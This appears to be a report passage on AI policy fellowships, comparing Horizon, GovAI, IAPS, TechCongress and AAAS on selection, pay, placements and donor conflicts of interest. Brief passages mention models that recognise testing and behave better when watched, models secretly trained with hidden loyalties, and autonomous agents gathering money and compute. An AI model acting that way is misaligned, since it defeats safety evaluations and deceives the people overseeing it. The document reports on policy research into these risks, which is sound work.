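Choosing recruits for shared views on risk also carries a political risk. Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was covertly influencing Washington by funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Forlini reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, had called the movement's ideology dangerous. If hosts come to believe that a programme selects fellows for such views, even fellows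 who don't hold them may lose offers. Recruiting mainly through effective altruism would also tilt a cohort politically, since about 70% of the movement's members lean left.

Choosing experts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The Washington Examiner reported that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has argued that Horizon's fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He objects to who pays the fellows, so his argument would apply equally to an expert who had never thought about catastrophic risk.

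Motivation and ability may compete less than this debate suggests. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment conducted during national recruitment for a new health care job in Zambia. Offering career opportunities attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less able. The more talented applicants cared just as much, and they got the jobs. The study found that these recruits did better work and that child malnutrition fell by 25%.

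The Zambian result is relevant to how much a fellowship should pay. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that very high salaries could attract people who would not later work for government pay. If AI specialists resemble the Zambian health workers, a selective programme could advertise good pay and prospects and still recruit people who are almost as public-spirited. The study measured a general wish to help others, though, not concern about AI.

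### When to choose an ally and when to choose an expert

Economists call this a delegation problem. A principal, the person who wants something done, chooses an agent who may know more but want something different. The simplest advice, known as the "ally principle", is to choose the agent whose aims are closest to the principal's. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, explains that earlier models support this advice when agents differ only in their aims. The advice can fail when agents also differ in ability or information, as fellowship applicants do.

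A simple calculation shows when expertise is worth more than shared views. Suppose a principal wants advice on how strict a reporting rule for AI companies should be. An adviser can miss the principal's ideal because she wants a rule that is stricter or looser by an amount *b*, and because she misjudges the facts, with random errors of typical size *s*. If those errors average out to zero, her average squared miss is *b*² + *s*².

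An ally with *b* = 1 and *s* = 4 has an average squared miss of 17. An expert with *b* = 3 and *s* = 2 has an average squared miss of 13, so the principal should choose the expert. If the expert's aims were further from the principal's, at *b* = 4, her average would rise to 20 and the ally would be the better choice. Expertise therefore matters most when the facts are hard to establish, while shared aims matter most when the facts are fairly clear and people disagree about what to do.

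More knowledge can do harm when aims differ, which the calculation doesn't allow for. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a principal can do worse when a misaligned agent becomes better informed. Suppose a funder wants safety tests for any model with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous, while an adviser wants them only at 50% or above. Both think each model in a group has a 60% chance of being dangerous, so the adviser supports testing them all. She then learns enough to split the group into halves with chances of 80% and 40%. She now opposes testing the 40% half, although the funder still wants it tested.

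There is also a case for hiring someone who is less sure of the right answer than the person hiring them. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) imagine a president choosing a minister to decide between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them and the wrong one is worth 0. The minister can investigate to find out which is right, but the effort reduces his payoff by 0.2. If he is already 90% sure, he expects 0.9 without investigating and 0.8 if he investigates, so he doesn't investigate. If he is only 60% sure, investigating raises his expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, so he does.

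In their fuller model, the best agent leans the same way as the principal but less strongly, even if the agent only gives advice, as most fellows do. A funder who worries about catastrophic risk might therefore learn more from someone who thinks a catastrophe quite possible than from someone who is certain of it. The principal and agent in this model have the same goals and differ only in their beliefs, but Ilinov and colleagues show that the right difference in preferences would work equally well. The best agent would still lean the principal's way, so this doesn't support hiring someone who wouldn't care if a catastrophe happened.

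How much weight to give shared views depends on whom the recruit will work for. A small research organisation hiring its own staff can openly prefer people who share its mission. But a congressional fellow works for an elected member, and a programme that treated her as an agent of its donors would be doing what its critics accuse it of.

Such a programme might gain little anyway. In Jo's model, a subordinate proposes a policy and the boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort. Suppose the possible policies lie on a line, with the donor's favourite at 0 and the boss's at 10, and the boss will accept any proposal within 4 points of his own favourite. A fellow who agrees completely with the donor can get no policy closer to 0 than 6, and a fellow whose own favourite is 6 gets the same result. A fellow's private views matter more when her work is harder to check, as it may be in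 an office where nobody else understands AI. A second person there who can read a technical draft would limit the influence of either kind of recruit.

### What programmes say they do

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants listed three main criteria besides the right level of seniority: sufficient alignment with its "longtermist interests and priorities", evidence of fit for policy work, and some relevant expertise. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. In a question session that August, Open Philanthropy said applicants also had to explain how their plans fitted its goals. When asked how the scheme differed from older fellowships such as TechCongress, staff said they were particularly keen to support people who shared their focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

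Open Philanthropy expected to give more weight to communication skills and the ability to work with people who disagree than to knowledge, because it could teach fellows how Congress works more easily than it could change their personalities.

That fellowship became Horizon's, and the stated policy is now different. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon has defended the fellowship as "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and said it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Its published criteria fit that statement. *Horizon Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2025) reproduces a call that covers applicants' motivations and experience and states that competitive candidates should be able to explain their subject to a non-expert. For Horizon's Career Accelerator, La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists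 a passion for public service and earlier work on AI or policy. Neither call requires concern about catastrophic risk.

A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and that some were sceptical. The source was unnamed and relied on socialising with fellows, but some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

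A programme can favour one set of views without asking about them. An effective altruism opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and people who follow that board are more likely than most to worry about AI risk. Universities such as Binghamton University also advertise the fellowship, which widens the pool. Horizon could show more clearly whether its programme favours certain views by having an outside researcher survey applicants anonymously before selection, then publish how the views of successful and unsuccessful applicants compared. If the two groups held similar views but both differed greatly from other technology policy staff, the cause would be recruitment rather than screening.

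### Interviews, work tests and references

Horizon says its assessors mark application materials without knowing who wrote them, which reduces the advantage of a famous university or a familiar name. An applicant's wording can still reveal something about her background, for example if she writes about "longtermist priorities". Paying applicants for the work test makes it easier for people with less spare time or money to take part.

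The best evidence on how well such tools work comes from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; journal publication 2022), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It estimates each tool's validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later overall job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

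The figures below are the 2022 estimates as reported in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts each average into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would do the job better, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Selection tool | Average validity | Validity exceeded in about 90% of settings | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
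|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Measure of vocational interests | 0.24 | −0.08 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way. This works much better on average than an open-ended conversation, where a shared acquaintance or opinion can easily sway the interviewer. Years of experience predict very little, so a programme looking for expertise should test what people know instead of counting years. Of the listed predictors, vocational interests may be the closest to caring about the subject. They help on average, but their usefulness varies widely.

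Most of these estimates are lower than older ones, which put work samples at 0.54, but the estimate for vocational interests rose from 0.10. Employers hire people with similar scores, which can make a test look less useful than it is, so researchers had adjusted their results upwards. Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80% of the studies tested existing employees whom the employer had chosen in some other way. This narrowed the range of their scores much less than hiring on the test would have, so the adjustment was too large.

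No single tool is very accurate, but combining several gives better predictions. Work samples and knowledge tests are less suitable for beginners who will learn the job after they arrive, as many junior fellows do. The average gap between Black and White candidates' scores was also larger on work samples (0.67 standard deviations) than in structured interviews (0.23), so a programme that wants a diverse cohort should be careful about relying on a work test alone.

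Sackett and colleagues give no figure for reference checks. A former manager may know what a three-hour test cannot reveal, such as whether a candidate finishes dull work or gets on with people she disagrees with. But candidates choose their own referees, and in a small field the referee may be a friend of the assessor. Asking every referee the same questions would help.

The studies measured job performance, so these figures don't show whether a recruit will stay in AI policy or reduce catastrophic risk. Concern about risk is easy to fake, since an applicant can learn the right phrases from a free course. Answers about what she has already done, such as turning down a better-paid job, are harder to fake.

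### One place and two candidates

Suppose a programme has one place left and marks candidates out of 10 for concern about catastrophic risk and for expertise. Candidate A has run a university group on AI risk and written two papers on the subject, but knows little about trade law. She scores 9 for concern and 5 for expertise. Candidate B has spent eight years advising chip companies on export rules and thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely. He scores 5 for concern and 8 for expertise.

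If concern counts for 60% and expertise for 40%, A wins by 7.4 to 6.2. If the weights are 30% and 70%, B wins by 7.1 to 6.2. The two candidates tie when concern counts for about 43%. If the assessors scored A's concern one point too high, then with the corrected score she would win only if concern counted for more than half. An error of one point is quite likely with tools this imprecise.

B is the better choice for a post at the Bureau of Industry and Security, where he would use his knowledge of export rules and his managers could direct his work. A might be better for a three-person research group on catastrophic risk, where the director rarely has time to read a draft but can help her with the law.

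For government placements, the evidence favours setting a modest minimum level of concern about AI risk, then ranking the candidates who meet it by expertise and fit for policy work. With a minimum of 4, B would get the place, but a brilliant lawyer who thought the subject silly would not. Assessors could ask both candidates for the best argument against their own view of the risk and what evidence would change their minds. They should mark the quality of the reasoning, whatever the candidate's view.

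## Junior research posts at think tanks

Think tanks can hire people who understand AI but aren't ready for a government office. Junior researchers write for officials from the start, but a supervisor reads their drafts first, so they can fix early mistakes before those end up in a bill. Their publications give later employers work to judge, and they meet congressional staff and officials at briefings. They can also start without a security clearance, because most of the work relies on public sources.

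A public record can also make it harder for junior researchers to get later jobs. In 2025, CSET research analysts Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan joined a senior colleague in writing an op-ed against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. They warned that Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot", and CSET reprinted the passage in its 2025 annual report. An office that supported the moratorium might not interview them, while one that opposed it might count the article in their favour.

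### From a question to a briefing

*my reflections on doing a research fellowship* is a first-hand account of nine weeks on the Pivotal Fellowship in London, which is slightly shorter than GovAI's or IAPS's programme. The writer had a legal background and wanted to study the liability of AI companies in the UK for harm caused by their systems. Three or four suitable mentors were unavailable, and the writer found a mentor only shortly before the fellowship started.

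The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the question. The mentor suggested papers, and the fellow wrote outlines and lists of smaller questions, then sent outside experts short documents that would take 15 to 20 minutes to read. The fellow brought their comments to a weekly meeting with the mentor. A research manager, who was not an expert on liability, checked that the work was on schedule.

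The fellow spent the next three weeks circulating rough drafts. In group sessions, other fellows left comments and discussed them, which showed where a non-lawyer would get lost. The fellow spent the last three weeks rewriting and finished the paper on time. Most of the others finished theirs after the fellowship ended.

Few officials have time to read a full paper on liability. The former fellow advises newcomers to decide who they are writing for before choosing a format, and suggests, for example, a memo to members of Parliament instead of a paper. A memo on liability might describe, in a page, one gap in the law, a change that would close it and the companies likely to object.

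IAPS fellows present their projects in the final week. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* describes one fellow, Steven Veld, a student of computer science and mathematics who drafted recommended revisions to a congressional bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. He also prepared a briefing for congressional staff on evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Staffers need to understand this before relying on a company's safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. IAPS doesn't report whether the bill's sponsors adopted any of his revisions.

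### GovAI's fellowships and Research Scholar posts

GovAI's seasonal fellowships last three months. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000 for twelve weeks in London, and the *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered $21,000 for twelve weeks in Washington. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a research proposal with their supervisor. The result can be anything from a journal article to an op-ed.

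Neither fellowship requires a degree. London applicants submit a written application and take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes. The best then go on to a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. GovAI can sponsor short visas for London, but Washington fellows must already have the right to work in the United States. The Washington programme may also take government staff and think-tank researchers part time, which lets them try research without leaving their jobs.

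GovAI gives two figures for its 2025 fellows, 74 and 81. The higher is probably right, because GovAI describes its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%. That fits an increase from 81, while an increase from 74 would be 35%.

Research Scholars stay for a year and can take on several projects, such as policy research, advising officials or starting a new organisation. GovAI supported 15 of them in 2025. That July, Wildeford listed their salary as £75,000 to £95,000, compared with £52,000 a year for London fellows. The longer contract makes it easier to take on a subject that needs more than one paper.

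GovAI also lends some scholars to public bodies, an arrangement called a secondment. Recent hosts include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD, where two people from GovAI supported the unit that studies possible futures. A secondment gives scholars government experience, which employers told MATS was scarce, and leaves them a post to return to. Three former scholars have taken longer-term research jobs at GovAI, and others have moved to the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft.

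### The IAPS fellowship and what its fellows produced

The next IAPS fellowship, for up to 45 people, runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, plus $3,000 if they work from Washington or London instead of remotely. Everyone spends the first two weeks in Washington, meeting experts and planning projects. For the other ten weeks, each fellow works with a mentor from IAPS or another organisation and has weekly career coaching. IAPS looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding what AI will mean for society, and does not expect technical expertise.

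Dave Banerjee, a former security engineer, used a 2025 fellowship to write about tampering with AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that adversaries have more reason to interfere with these systems as government agencies use them for intelligence analysis and military operations. They want agencies to be able to trust that nobody has secretly modified a system to change its behaviour. Another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, uses the report in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* to explain how someone could train a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests whenever it had the chance. This shows that other policy researchers have read Banerjee's work, but not that any agency has changed how it buys or checks AI. Banerjee now works at IAPS and, helped by the fellowship, mentors trainees at MATS.

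Fellows can also contribute to a larger report. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues) examines AI systems that could plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own. Three of its six authors were 2025 fellows. One of them, Aditya Singh, studied how such systems might obtain money and computing power. A joint report lets a beginner work on something too large for one person to finish in three months, but makes it harder for a later employer to tell which parts she wrote.

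Su Zeynep Cizem co-led the Global Call for AI Red Lines at The Future Society, a nonprofit, and helped launch it at the United Nations General Assembly. The call sought international commitments to prevent unacceptable risks from AI. Her work was closer to diplomacy and required persuading and organising people, skills that fellows get little chance to practise when writing a research paper.

### Junior jobs at RAND and CSET

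RAND and CSET also employ researchers in ordinary jobs. In July 2025 RAND's technology and security centre was hiring researchers and project managers to work on AI chips, American AI policy and Europe. Wildeford recommended the jobs partly for their access to classified government work. They were also open to non-Americans, who cannot normally get a US clearance, so at least some of the work must not have required one. RAND also has a fellowship in technology and security policy, which at least one person joined after the Foundation for American Innovation's programme, according to the foundation's alumni list.

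An analyst at CSET can practise several kinds of policy work in a year. Besides the op-ed, Narayanan presented research at an engineering conference and an AI workshop in 2025, and Venkatram helped organise a workshop on using AI to detect disease outbreaks. CSET's biotechnology team briefed congressional staff and national security agencies. A three-month fellow, by contrast, may complete one paper and one presentation. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, was offering research assistants three-year appointments, which are long enough for them to see how officials respond to a first report and improve the next.

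### Moving from one fellowship to another

A three-month fellowship may be long enough to write a paper but too short to find a job. More than half of the fellows in the latest IAPS cohort extended their stay by four to twelve weeks. Some probably wanted to finish a project, and others may have had no job lined up.

At least three of the 27 people on the 2025 IAPS page had already done another AI fellowship, as had at least five of the 28 in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. A second fellowship can make sense for someone like Calvin Duff, who spent ten years in the British Foreign Office before going to GovAI and IAPS, and may have needed time to change subject. A recent graduate who does two fellowships is in a weaker position, because she could finish both without ever having held a permanent job.

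The application deadlines make this pattern more likely. Someone who wanted to follow the spring 2027 IAPS fellowship with GovAI's summer one had to apply to GovAI by 22 November 2026, before IAPS expected to finish choosing its fellows. Someone accepted by both would have 24 weeks of paid work over about 27 weeks, but would also have to look for a permanent job while finishing two projects. The Pivotal fellow regretted not applying for more jobs during the programme, and later decided it had been a mistake to think a finished paper was necessary first.

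About 60% of GovAI's alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. In 2026 GovAI advertised a role that might include continuing career support after the fellowship. Adding year-long posts would probably help more, because scholars would have time to make contacts before the next round of applications.

### Research that no official requested

GovAI's research fellows choose their own topics, so they can spend three months on a question that no official is asking. IAPS fellows usually join work that their supervisor is already doing. A good supervisor will know which decisions are coming up, but a fellow with an unusual idea may have to put it aside.

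Research that nobody requested can still prove useful. In 2025 Craig Jolley, a senior fellow at IAPS, worked on a system for the United States and China to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. After President Trump's 2026 summit in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold official talks on AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, soon offered provisional recommendations. It pointed out that the existing military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice of a call, which is far too slow if an AI system is attacking power grids. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, then proposed a permanent forum in time for a meeting between the two governments. Jolley is not an author of either piece, so it isn't clear how much they drew on his work. But IAPS was studying the problem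 before the talks were announced, and could offer officials a detailed proposal when they needed one.

A fellow can't know whether such an opportunity will come, but she can at least name the office that would use her work and the decision it would affect. If neither she nor her supervisor can name them, she should probably choose another question.

### Donors and supervisors

GovAI's funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Both have also proposed projects for GovAI fellows. A fellow could therefore train partly at Coefficient Giving's expense, do a project for it, and then apply to a think tank that it also funds. She would have a reason to avoid criticising its grants or its views on AI risk, even if nobody asked her to.

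Relying on the same donors also means that training and jobs could lose funding at the same time. If Coefficient Giving left the field, as the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear policy, fellowships might close just as their graduates' likely employers stopped hiring. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, so it would now have more funding to replace. RAND is less exposed because it does much of its work for government, although government contracts can end too.

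More money would not quickly solve the shortage of supervisors. GovAI's three cohorts in 2025 averaged 27 fellows, but it had 17 researchers at the end of that year, so it also draws supervisors from outside. In Washington, one research manager looks after about ten fellows. A manager can keep a project on schedule, but a fellow writing about chip exports also needs someone who knows the subject well enough to spot mistakes. If an expert spent three hours a week meeting each fellow and reading drafts, 45 IAPS fellows would need 135 hours a week, which is more than three full-time experts could provide.

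Supervisors also leave. Oliver Guest, who led international strategy at IAPS, took his expertise to the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2026, leaving IAPS without someone who could have trained several more experts. IAPS eases the shortage by using mentors from RAND, The Future Society and elsewhere. Mentors can decline a fellow, which is sensible because a reluctant mentor is unlikely to read drafts carefully.

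### GovAI's Applied Track

GovAI created the Applied Track in response to the shortage of organisers and communicators, and has since changed who proposes the projects. In the first call, *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows were to choose their own projects and work on them with a mentor. In the next round, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI and its partners proposed the projects. The UK AI Security Institute was a partner in summer 2026.

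That change should make the work more useful, because a partner that proposes a project presumably wants the result. It also lets a possible employer see how the fellow works. Past applied projects included running an event series, designing a course for policymakers and writing memos on policies then under discussion. The first cohort finished only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track leads to more jobs than a research fellowship.

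### Whether AI is replacing junior researchers

Junior researchers often begin by searching the literature, summarising documents and writing first drafts, and AI can now do much of this work. In one randomised trial described in GovAI's annual report, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. At those rates, a memo that once took 10 hours would take about 4 to 7.5 hours. A senior researcher who saves that much time might not hire an assistant.

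GovAI's and IAPS's plans don't yet suggest a decline in junior posts. GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25% to 50% in 2026 and to go from 15 Research Scholars to between 18 and 20. The spring 2027 IAPS fellowship has room for many more people than the 28 listed for 2026. But both organisations are growing, their field is attracting more money, and they might have planned even more junior posts without AI. Many of the places are also for training, which a programme may offer even if it doesn't need assistants.

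The IAPS cohorts have also become more senior. The 2025 page lists 22 ordinary fellows and five senior fellows, and the 2026 page lists 18 ordinary and ten senior. That could reflect who applied or a decision to recruit more experienced people, so it is weak evidence that AI is displacing beginners. A better test would be to compare advertisements for research assistants with those for senior researchers at a fixed group of think tanks over several years.

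Even if the number of posts doesn't fall, beginners may learn less from them. Someone who has never read many agency documents may not notice when an AI summary leaves out an important exception. Supervisors could have fellows do some of this work unaided before using AI, then ask them to find the errors in an AI-written memo. That would take more of the supervisors' time, which is already scarce.

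## Placing fellows in legislatures and agencies

A fellow in a congressional office may help draft a bill, while a think-tank researcher who wants to change it must first persuade the office to read her memo. An outside organisation usually pays the fellow, because few offices have money for a technical adviser. Fellowships bring technical knowledge into government quickly, but they also mean that private donors pay some of the people who work on AI law.

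### The Horizon Fellowship from application to job

Under Horizon's 2027 fellowship call, as Binghamton University reproduced it, applicants choose between Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years of full-time work experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. The standard level is for people with a doctorate or at least three years of relevant experience. Competitive applicants know a technology well, whether from a job, research, coursework or serious private study.

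Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026, three months after the application deadline. The selection process, including a paid work test, fits into those three months. Successful applicants can keep their jobs or finish their degrees during the ten weeks of part-time training. It includes talks by people with long experience of Washington and ends with a weekend there, where fellows meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

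Fellows then have about two months to find a host. With Horizon's help, they decide which offices to approach. Most fellows receive several offers, and Horizon reports that nearly all find a host. The high placement rate is limited evidence of demand, since an office may accept a free adviser whom it would never pay for.

Horizon pays a standard fellow a $130,000 salary, a $17,000 stipend for benefits and $3,000 for professional development, plus up to $3,000 if she has to move to Washington. A twelve-month placement costs up to $153,000, not counting selection and training. The salary has risen 24% since 2023, when it was $105,000.

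Junior fellows serve for six months instead of twelve. A fellow who gets a second term can change hosts, for instance by moving from a think tank to Congress after a year. Past hosts include the Commerce Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House select committee on China. The work isn't always about AI. One member of the first cohort helped run the health department's programme of free COVID-19 tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

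Horizon offers career advice during the placement, but a fellow's best chance of a permanent job may be with the host, which has had a year to judge her work. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon fellow full time. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which aims to place people with policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

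*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) recounts how TechCongress began. Travis Moore, then legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, had to work out Waxman's position on a complicated cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he asked a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He founded TechCongress in late 2015 so that other offices would have someone independent to ask.

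TechCongress's early-career fellows have two to six years of experience or a recent graduate degree, and its senior fellows have at least eight years of experience. TechCongress's *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes a selection process of eight to ten weeks. Applicants submit two essays, a technology policy memo and a résumé without their name on it, and the best have two interviews. There is no separate work test, but the memo serves a similar purpose. AI can write a passable memo, and TechCongress doesn't forbid applicants from using it, but reminds them that everyone else has the same tools.

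Unlike Horizon fellows, TechCongress fellows begin full time before they have a host. They spend three weeks learning how Congress works and visiting companies, universities and civil society groups, then three weeks meeting with offices. TechCongress arranges many of the meetings, but the fellows lead the search. Every fellow so far has found a place. Committees whose work requires security clearances may be reluctant to take fellows, since the fellowship doesn't require a clearance.

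TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in 2026. One works on export controls and semiconductors for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, another on AI governance and online safety for Senator Brian Schatz, and a third on privacy for Representative Lori Trahan. Moore told Bordelon that he considered it a red flag when applicants wanted to work only on AI. TechCongress therefore suits a technologist willing to spend much of the year on other subjects, while Horizon better suits someone set on AI or biotechnology.

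The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older and larger programme. It has placed scientists in government for about 50 years, including more than 270 in 2023. The State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology* lists the requirements for the department's AAAS fellows, who must be US citizens with a doctorate, or with a master's in engineering and three years of experience. An experienced programmer with only a bachelor's degree could apply to Horizon or TechCongress but not to AAAS. Finalists for AAAS agency posts interview with several offices, and both sides have a say in the match.

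AAAS added six AI fellows in Congress in 2023, which it called a rapid response cohort. The cohort, renamed the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, is now a regular part of the programme, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS has also begun placing some fellows in nonprofits, think tanks and companies.

The table lists terms from these programmes, the pay that TechCongress (2026) advertised for 2027, and an older AAAS pay range from the University of New Hampshire.

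| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Knowledge of an emerging technology | Ability to understand and explain technology | Doctorate, or engineering master's plus three years' experience |
| Size | Over 100 fellows and alumni in total | 15 fellows placed in 2026 | More than 270 fellows in 2023 |
| Annual rate of pay | $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000+ | $78,000 or $100,600 | $89,000 to $116,000 |
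| Usual term | 6 or 12 months, sometimes renewable | 10 or 12 months | 12 months, usually renewable |
| Who chooses the host | Fellow applies and host makes an offer | Fellow leads the search and host agrees | Fellow and host, after interviews |

Pay could easily decide where a mid-career engineer applies. Horizon pays $130,000, almost 30% more than TechCongress offers its senior fellows. An early-career TechCongress fellow who serves for ten months earns $65,000 and needs another job two months sooner than a standard Horizon fellow.

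### What the law allows

Three news reports cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a nonprofit pay fellows in both Congress and the executive branch (Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*; the Washington Examiner article on Horizon; and Lazzaro's 2023 *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The Act's text supports this for agencies but fits congressional offices poorly.

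The Act's definition of a federal agency, in section 3371 of title 5 of the US Code, includes executive agencies, military departments and courts. It also includes some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and OPM can add similar ones. The definition doesn't name the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices.

An agency that borrows a nonprofit's employee under the Act can repay the nonprofit for all, some or none of her salary. While she is on loan, she counts as an agency employee under several ethics laws. One of them, section 208 of title 18, makes it a crime for her to take part in an official matter that affects her own financial interests or her employer's. If Horizon lent her to the Commerce Department, the law would cover Horizon's financial interests but not those of a foundation that funds Horizon, unless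 she had some other link to the foundation.

Congress has its own rules for fellows. Under Senate Rule 41, when someone works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay, the supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who is paying, how much, and what the person does. The House generally bars private subsidies for official work but allows fellowships as temporary educational programmes. Under its ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit their sponsors, except through what the fellows learn.

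That guidance is open to dispute. If a donor wants stricter AI rules and a fellow helps to write them, the donor benefits, though perhaps not financially. TechCongress makes its fellows follow the House and Senate ethics rules, including limits on gifts and on payments for speeches. These rules are good at preventing lobbyists from paying fellows for speeches, but they don't settle whether a fellow's salary itself creates a conflict of interest.

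### Politico's report and the case against Horizon

In October 2023, while the Senate was working on its first major AI bills, Politico reported on the AI fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were the majority leader's main partners on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to obtain licences, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

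Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called this arrangement a conflict of interest. He wanted fellows to stay off issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and not to draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. An Open Philanthropy web page had listed drafting legislation and educating members among the fellows' likely tasks.

The possible gain was partly financial. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, another AI company, and one of its programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect the leading firms because only a few companies could cope with it. On this account, a fellow could promote a rule out of sincere concern for safety and still make her funder's investments more valuable.

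Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, predicted the opposite. He said rules for the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while smaller developers with less dangerous systems would escape them. Much depends on where the law sets its threshold. A $5 million licence is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up if the law applies to that start-up. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, so the company did not seem to expect an obvious benefit from it. Moskovitz also promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy, which removes the personal profit but would leave more money for causes he supports.

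Critics also thought the fellows would distract Congress from problems AI was already causing. Raji named bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written a White House document on AI rights, worried that Congress would pass one AI law and then lose interest. If he is right, a fellow who interests a senator in catastrophic risk could use up attention that would otherwise have gone to discrimination. The time the fellow herself spends on catastrophic risk matters less, because without outside money the office might have had nobody working on AI at all.

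The same donor, Open Philanthropy, also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent contacts a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. A staffer who checked a Horizon fellow's opinion with RAND might think she had two independent views. RAND said its funders do not influence its conclusions, but a donor can shape a debate just by choosing which experts to fund.

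David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, objected to how indirect the funding was. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group using a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Horizon named its fellows and their hosts on its website, where Politico found much of its information, but colleagues who knew that Horizon paid a fellow might not have known who funded the organization.

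Politico showed that Horizon fellows had access to important offices, but it had much less evidence of what they did there. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said Blumenthal made his own decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor and science law. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides. Hosts have a reason to play down a fellow's influence, so these replies don't settle how much influence the fellows had.

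### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

Two years later the Washington Examiner wrote about export controls, which many effective altruists support as a way to keep advanced chips out of China. It found from Horizon's own profiles that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

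These profiles are good evidence that fellows worked on the subject, but that work was part of their hosts' ordinary business. The bureau administers export controls, so a data scientist there would naturally study them. The House committee still wants this kind of help, since it has a TechCongress fellow working on export controls in 2026.

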